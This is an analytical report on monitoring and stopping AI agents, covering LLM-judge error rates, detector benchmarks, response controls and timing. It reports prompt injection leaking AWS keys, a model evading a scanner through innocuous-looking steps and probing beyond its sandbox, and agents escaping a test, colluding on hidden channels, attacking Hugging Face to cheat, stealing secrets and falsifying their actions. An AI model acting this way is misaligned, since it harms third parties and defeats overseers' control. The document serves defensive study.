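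The same calculation weakens a claim in *StepShield*. The paper says that 60% of its LLM judge's alerts would be real "at realistic base rates", but that figure assumes that 8.1% of sessions are rogue, as in the paper's test set. If one session in 10,000 were rogue, the judge's 5.6% false-positive rate would produce 560 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 590 would be real.

Larger tests exist, but their cases may be very similar. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* calculates that no false positives in 10,000 samples would put the upper limit on their rate at 0.038%, or about four a day at Uber's volume. But it generated its samples from templates, and 10,000 variations on a few templates give much less assurance than 10,000 sessions by different employees with different jobs.

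### Judging one action at a time

Claude Code users can approve commands themselves or use "auto mode", in which an LLM judge decides whether to allow actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives error rates on real work, which few other companies have published.

Fixed rules first allow actions that can't do much harm, such as reading files and editing them within the project. Everything else goes to a judge that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first step, the judge outputs a one-word decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If that decision is to block, a second step reviews the action with longer reasoning before the final decision.

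Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As with Uber's triage, each step that removes false alarms also loses some real cases. The 17% is based on so few examples that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

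These rates apply to single actions, so they aren't directly comparable with ADR's rates for whole sessions. If the judge checks 28 calls in a session and its errors are independent, a 0.4% false-positive rate gives an 11% chance of at least one false block. That is tolerable in auto mode, where the agent usually tries another approach. It would be a serious problem if each block went to an analyst, because 10,000 such sessions a day would produce over 1,100 false alerts.

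Uber's detector, ADR, uses the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls, but Anthropic removes both, so its judge reads only the user's messages and the tool calls. Tool results can contain planted instructions, and the agent's reasoning could persuade the judge to accept a bad action. Adding this material back made the judge worse at catching overeager actions. The judge missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

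With this design, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't tell whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injected text. A detector that investigates sessions afterwards has a stronger reason to read the tool results, because an analyst will want to know where an attack came from.

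In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. As with the payments to Alice and Mallory, the hard part is deciding what the user authorised. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

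### People and outside testers

An LLM judge with these error rates may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell as the session went on, to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

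The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless developers are. But Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of requests, and they probably don't read every one closely.

Anthropic hired two outside groups to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the judge after seeing some of them, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure covers both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't.

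The other group, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the judge, because only 0.09% succeeded on average when the researchers switched auto mode off. The models themselves had ignored almost every attack, which left the judge hardly anything to catch.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent. With GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, the reviewer cut the share of attacks that succeeded by about two thirds, from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic paid for this test of its competitor's product, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

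BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment with a less favourable result for auto mode. Claude took 253 actions across 128 scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Another Claude model graded the actions, and people checked its work.

The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge, because the fixed rules had already let them through. The judge reviewed 91 actions it should have caught and missed 64 of them, or 70%. That is still about four times Anthropic's 17%. The experimenters deliberately varied the requests and the damage a mistake could do, so their figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but the gap shows how much a miss rate depends on who chooses the cases.

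### Independent product tests

Companies that want to buy a detector have very few independent results to go by. *The Blind Spot*, an article on thesythesis.ai, reports that a benchmark published in March 2026 tested six commercial products on 537 scenarios. The article claims that the best products caught over 95% of prompt injections but only 9% to 18% of unauthorised tool calls.

The AgentShield benchmark isn't independent. Its developer, doronp, disclosed in a forum post that he also runs AgentGuard, which tops the *AgentShield Benchmark* leaderboard with 98.4 points out of 100 and no false positives. Unlike with the other products, the vendor ran AgentGuard's test itself, on its own computers, and used cryptographic signatures to prove that nobody had altered the results. The signatures can't rule out that someone built the product with the test's questions in mind.

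The leaderboard doesn't support the article's main claim either. None of the seven products it now lists fits the article's description, though the results may have changed since the first run. The three products with the lowest scores for tool abuse (8.9%, 12.5% and 17.5%) caught only 63% to 77% of prompt injections. The three that caught over 95% of injections also caught at least 86% of tool abuse.

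The scoring also penalizes false alarms lightly. The second-place product, a free classifier from the company Deepset, flagged about 37% of harmless requests and lost only 11 points for it. Those requests, which include creative writing and medical questions, are very different from the long coding sessions that caused most false alarms at Uber.

SecureIQLab, a testing company, has announced a more promising test. *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes testing up to 20 vendors on 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false positives. One of these uses harmless text that quotes a malicious prompt, which could easily fool a pattern-based rule. Products also lose points if they block an attack without logging it. The test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), follows a standard for testing anti-malware products. SecureIQLab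 aimed to publish results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, but none appear to be public yet.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, reports that SecureIQLab tested a related product, F5's AI guardrails, in early 2026 with 19,679 malicious inputs and gave it a combined score of 98.36%. This score alone can't show how F5 compares with its competitors. KuppingerCole also warns that claims about such products often lack reproducible testing.

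SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* covers 12 products that filter traffic to websites and APIs. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. These products don't follow an agent's session, so a perfect score doesn't mean they would have detected Cursor reading a developer's keys.

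## What can responders stop, revoke or undo, and how fast?

A correct alert is useful only if someone can still act on it. With EDR, an analyst can mainly kill a process, quarantine a file or isolate a machine. These actions suit malware, which nobody wants on the machine. But an agent is usually software the company wants to keep, doing work an employee is waiting for. Much of the harm it can do also happens on other computers.

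### What EDR's controls do to an agent

Suppose an analyst learns that a developer's Cursor is following instructions in the malicious Jira ticket. Killing the Cursor process ends the agent loop, so the model can't request any more actions. But this doesn't recall a web request Cursor has already sent, and it may not stop a script the agent started or a command the agent scheduled for later. A remote MCP server may also finish a job it has already accepted.

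Isolating the laptop stops new traffic in both directions. If the model runs at a provider, the agent stops because it can't reach the model. If the model runs on the laptop, the agent can keep editing and deleting local files. AWS keys already copied off the laptop will still work from any other computer until someone revokes them.

Quarantining a file does nothing here because the instructions were in a ticket. It would help if an attacker had hidden them in a file of standing instructions such as *AGENTS.md*, but the analyst would first have to find that file, and a malware signature won't match a few sentences of English.

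None of these controls works on an agent running on a vendor's servers. They also can't repair damage to business records. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives examples of an agent that pays a vendor twice and one that rewrites a reconciliation record, each with a valid login. Isolating the machine, which may be healthy, wouldn't correct the accounts.

### Narrower responses

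Responders need controls that act on a tool call, a session or a credential. Who has those controls depends on who runs each part of the agent.

| Response | Company's own server | Agent on a workstation | Agent hosted by a vendor | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one tool call | The company, in its own code | The company, through a hook or gateway | The vendor, or the customer if the product allows such rules | The agent leaves a job unfinished or tries a riskier route |
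| Pause for approval | The company | The user, or the company through a hook | The customer, if the product has an approval step | Work waits, and logins may expire |
| End the session | The company | The user, or an analyst who kills the process | The vendor, or the user if there is a stop button | A half-finished transaction |
| Revoke tokens | Whoever issued them | Whoever issued them | The customer for its own systems, the vendor for the rest | Other people and programs lose access |
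| Disconnect a tool | The company | The company, through settings or a gateway | The customer's administrator, if the connection is optional | Every session that needs the tool fails |
| Clear poisoned memory | The company | The user or company, if the notes are in local files | The vendor, or the customer if it can edit the notes | Useful notes and evidence disappear |
| Restore an earlier prompt or model | The company, if it kept a copy | The company for its own instructions, the vendor for the rest | The vendor | Old faults return |
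| Reverse completed actions | The owner of the affected system | The owner of the affected system | The owner of the affected system | Later, legitimate changes disappear too |

Refusing a single tool call does the least damage to useful work, because the agent receives the refusal as a result and can look for another way to do the task. The risk is that the other way may also be unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). A team that refuses tool calls should therefore count the refusals and pause the session after a few.

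Pausing an agent keeps its context and the state of its work, so an analyst can read the trace and then let the agent continue. But a pause delays the work. If the agent asks for approval at six in the evening and nobody answers until morning, its login may have expired and the files it was editing may have changed.

### Stopping halfway

Ending a session is riskier than pausing it because the agent may be between two steps that belong together. Suppose an agent pays a supplier by sending a request to the bank and then marking the invoice as paid in the accounting system. If a responder ends the session between these steps, the money has been sent but the invoice still looks unpaid, so another agent or a person may pay it again.

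A safer way to stop an agent is to let the current tool call return, start no new ones and give whoever takes over a list of the completed calls. This is less suitable when the current call is the harmful one, such as a large upload.

Software developers have older methods for limiting the damage. A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but it normally works within one database, and an agent's tool calls often go to different companies' systems. An idempotency key, a unique identifier that a program attaches to a request, works across companies. If a bank receives the same key twice, it makes only one payment. The program has to store the key outside the session. Otherwise, the next agent will create a new key and the bank will treat its request as a new payment.

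### Cutting off access

Once a secret has left the company, revoking it is usually the only response that limits what a thief can do with it. In the Jira case, the owner of the AWS account can disable the stolen keys, which stops every copy from working.

Revoking an agent's credential may disrupt other work that depends on it. In a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, the head of the identity company Aembit says that agents inherit human permissions and operate under shared accounts. Revoking a shared account's token stops the agent, but it can also log out the employee and break forgotten scheduled jobs. If the agent has its own account, responders can cut it off with much less disruption.

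Revocation can also be slow. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If an intruder has copied the key that signs the tokens, responders must replace the key, because the intruder can make new tokens with it.

Companies may not know how exposed they are. In an Aembit-funded survey of 228 IT and security professionals, one third didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials (Security Point Break, 2026).

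Disconnecting a tool is better when the attack comes in through that tool. If someone is sending malicious support emails that become Jira tickets, an administrator can remove the Jira connection from every developer's agent without first finding each bad ticket. The agents keep their other tools, but developers who rely on the connection will have to copy tickets by hand until it is restored.

### Cleaning up and undoing

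Poisoned text can survive the end of a session. If the user reopens the conversation from its saved log, the malicious ticket returns to the context. An agent with a memory may also have copied the instruction into a note, perhaps in different words. If the system recorded the source of each note, responders can delete the ones that came from the ticket. Otherwise, they may have to delete everything the agent saved after a certain date. They should copy the notes before deleting them, because the notes are evidence.

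Restoring an earlier prompt or model helps when an update has made the agent behave worse. Anthropic, for example, withdrew an instruction that had reduced Claude Code's quality. Rolling back is a poor response to prompt injection because the earlier version may obey the same planted instruction.

How far responders can reverse an action depends on the system the agent acted on. A developer can undo a bad code edit in seconds if the project has version history. A company can ask for the return of a mistaken payment, but the recipient may refuse. If an agent shares a confidential document, responders can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it.

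An incident with OpenAI's long-running model is an example of the last kind. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those as well, which made its method public. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. This disclosure probably did little harm, but closing the posting would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

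### How far an agent gets before an alert

An alert can prevent a harmful action only if the response arrives before the agent reaches that action. After a suspicious step, the number of further tool calls the agent can make is

*N* = (*w* + *v* + *h*) / *c*

where *w* is the wait until the sensor reads the step, *v* is the time the detector needs for a verdict, *h* is the time a person or program needs to respond, and *c* is the time per tool call.

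Uber's sensor runs once an hour, so *w* averages 1,800 seconds. Li and colleagues report a mean verdict time of 18.5 seconds on their benchmark and a 95th percentile of 37.9 seconds. They don't report *c*, so the table uses an assumed value of three seconds per tool call, including the inference that generates the call. The table also uses *h* = 0, on the assumption that the response is instant.

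| Arrangement | Time from the step to the verdict | Further tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly sensor, longest wait | 3,618.5 s | 1,206 |
| Hourly sensor, average wait | 1,818.5 s | 606 |
| Immediate reading, slow verdict | 37.9 s | 12 |
| Immediate reading, average verdict | 18.5 s | 6 |

At three seconds per call, a session with the benchmark's average of 28.5 tool calls lasts about 86 seconds. An hourly sensor has a 2.4% chance (86/3,600) of running during that session, so the session nearly always ends before the sensor has read any of it. If an analyst takes ten minutes to open the alert, the average delay is long enough for 806 calls.

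Reading the log immediately would help with long sessions, but it wouldn't protect the AWS keys. Once Cursor has read the credentials file, it can send the keys out with just one more call, and the average verdict takes as long as six calls.

The alternative is to make the agent wait for the verdict. If it waited 18.5 seconds before every call, the 86-second session would take another 527 seconds, or almost nine minutes. This is a rough upper estimate, because a single call contains less text than a whole session, but few developers would accept even a third of that delay.

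A company could instead hold only the actions it can't reverse. In the Jira case, the check could start when the agent reads the credentials file. The outbound request would come three seconds later and wait another 15.5 seconds for the verdict. Everything before the request would run at full speed. Irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance, though, because a shell command can do almost anything.

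A false alert takes up an analyst's time, perhaps the next morning, but a false block interrupts an employee at once and may leave a job half done. Blocking therefore works best with precise rules, while detectors that often need human judgment are better suited to alerts.

### Uber's credential hook

Uber moved from alerting to blocking for credentials that employees accidentally shared outside the company. Analysts couldn't keep up with the alerts, which often came only after a credential had left the company. Li and colleagues call the resulting risk irreversible. Replacing a credential prevents later use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

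The team then installed a hook in Cursor and Claude Code that scans each prompt before the agent receives it. The hook uses no language model. It compares the text with the known forms of keys and checks whether a string looks random. The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the *i*th distinct character. The word "password" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character. A 32-character string with no repeated character has 5. A threshold between these values would catch the long string and pass the word.

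Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook detected 206 real credentials and made six false detections, a precision of 97.2%, compared with 34% for alerts in the analysts' queue. The hook's task is much easier, because it judges strings with a fixed form rather than whole sessions. Its detections are also counted as distinct strings, so one harmless string could have blocked several prompts.

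The hook protects against an employee who pastes a key into a prompt. In the Jira attack, scanning the developer's prompt can't stop the leak because the prompt contains no key and the agent reads it from a file later. Uber would need another check on tool results or outgoing requests, where a fixed rule could still recognise an AWS key unless the agent had changed its form.

### What companies say they do

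Automatic blocking seems to be rare. In a January 2026 online survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope.

| Response to an agent that exceeds its scope | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Require human approval | 38% |
| Log the action | 24% |
| Block it automatically | 11% |

PYMNTS slightly overstates the case when it takes the last figure as a sign that most companies have no automatic way to stop such an agent. A real approval step also holds the action until somebody decides, so up to 49% of respondents may have a control that acts in time. These approvals may provide little protection, though, since Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they see.

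The respondents described their organisations' policies, and nobody tested whether the controls worked. Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The online sample may not represent companies in general.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and a team can't cut off an agent it doesn't know exists. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that old agents can keep their permissions and credentials long after anyone needs them.

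Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that agents have exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned that survey.

### Announced stop controls

EDR companies have begun to advertise controls that act on agents directly. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an "AI Kill Switch" for its Falcon Guardian product. The company says that its own AI agents first investigate abnormal behaviour and reach a verdict in seconds, and that the switch terminates an agent immediately.

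The features CrowdStrike lists as available now are more limited. An agent pauses when it calls a sensitive tool, and an analyst can approve the call, reject it with a written reason or read the agent's full trace. Analysts can also pause or stop an agent mid-task, but the company describes this only for agents in its own Charlotte AI and AgentWorks products. The feature meant to recognise abnormal agents was still due later in the quarter. The kill switch is in neither the list of available features nor the dated list of planned ones.

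SentinelOne claims its product can stop one agent "mid-action" while the rest of the workflow keeps running, Help Net Security reported. The company also says the product blocks prompt injection and credential theft before the action happens, asks for approval before an agent uses a high-risk tool, and can respond on its own within limits the customer sets.

Stopping one agent is better than isolating a machine on which five are working. But stopping an agent "mid-action" may leave a transaction half finished, and neither company explains what its product does about completed steps or whether stopping the agent also revokes its tokens. The announcements include no measured stopping times or tests, so a buyer should try the controls on an agent that is in the middle of changing two systems.

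### Monitoring a sequence of actions

A control that examines one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. In one case, a scanner blocked an attempt by OpenAI's long-running model to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got around the scanner through further steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. Its comments to the user openly described what it was doing.

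After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions as the session runs. If the monitor finds signs that the model is evading a user's restriction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines the work and may let the session continue.

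An advantage of giving this decision to the user rather than a security analyst is that the user knows what they asked for. But the user also wants the task finished and may see a pause mainly as an obstacle, and if the user is misusing the agent, the alert goes to the wrong person.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged every action they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model doesn't always repeat what it did and the environments weren't exact copies.

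The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other running machines under its owner's name and tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. An outside reviewer might rate these cases as more severe, since an ordinary company would investigate an employee who did the same.

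OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that post on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

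The next table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except that the times of Hugging Face's first and last recorded events come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). All times are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
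| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software server | An alert, after the server had stopped working |
| 9 July, 02:28, to 13 July, 14:14 | Agents acted against Hugging Face | Hugging Face, whose security team cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents made unusual requests to identity services inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security monitoring |
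| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began to stop the test runs | |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the agents to Hugging Face | Both companies, by comparing credentials and accounts |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. The agents had first obtained data from one of Hugging Face's production machines on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI made the connection.

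Hugging Face responded mostly as it would to an ordinary intrusion. It fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and began to replace other secrets as a precaution, according to SecurityBrief UK. Elastic (2026) claims that its existing endpoint and log rules already cover the types of behaviour involved. That is plausible, because Hugging Face never wanted these programs on its machines, so it didn't have to distinguish good sessions of an approved agent from bad ones. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack after reading a description of it, which is much easier than detecting it as it happens.

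Hugging Face reconstructed records of about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, according to the company's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds over the four and a half days, although most came within a single day. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the records, partly to separate real damage from decoy activity.

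Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's records were enough to show who was responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

### Alerts without a stop

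Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were passing messages to each other. The staff on call still advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

In hindsight this was the wrong decision, and it was probably wrong on the information available too, because stopping a test costs little. If a real problem would cause a loss *L*, a needless stop would cost *C*, and the probability of a real problem is *p*, stopping has the lower expected cost when

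*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If letting a run continue could cause a loss 99 times as large as the harm from a needless stop, responders should stop it whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. Needlessly stopping an agent halfway through a company's payroll would do much more harm, so its operator needs stronger evidence before stopping it.

On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early on 8 July. The responders had treated the server as the problem, but the agents still had the goal that had led them to break into it and the ability to do so. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response didn't yet understand how important the messages between agents were.

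On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the runs came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that delay, about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

Stopping everything took much longer than ending one session. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They rebuilt the compromised cluster and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away its weights. Six days later, they found another version still running.

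Agents can also mislead investigators. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some part of what they appeared to do, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it saw didn't affect the logs its monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if the log accurately recorded a command that did something other than what it appeared to do. In that case, the operating system's record of what the command did would be better evidence than the log.

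OpenAI has since set new rules for its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, the two limits allow about an hour, enough time for agents to take about 160 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

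OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for. Nobody outside the company has confirmed it, because METR's investigation didn't cover detection or response. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the run. The staff on call in June chose not to do that, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the new monitor.

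OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the incident. The delay was far longer in another 2026 incident, at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reportedly, the access happened on 18 June and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates alone don't show when anyone first noticed the access, or from which records. Only the owner of a system can reset its accounts and check what an intruder took, so those responses can't begin until the owner hears of the incident, even if the agent stopped months earlier.
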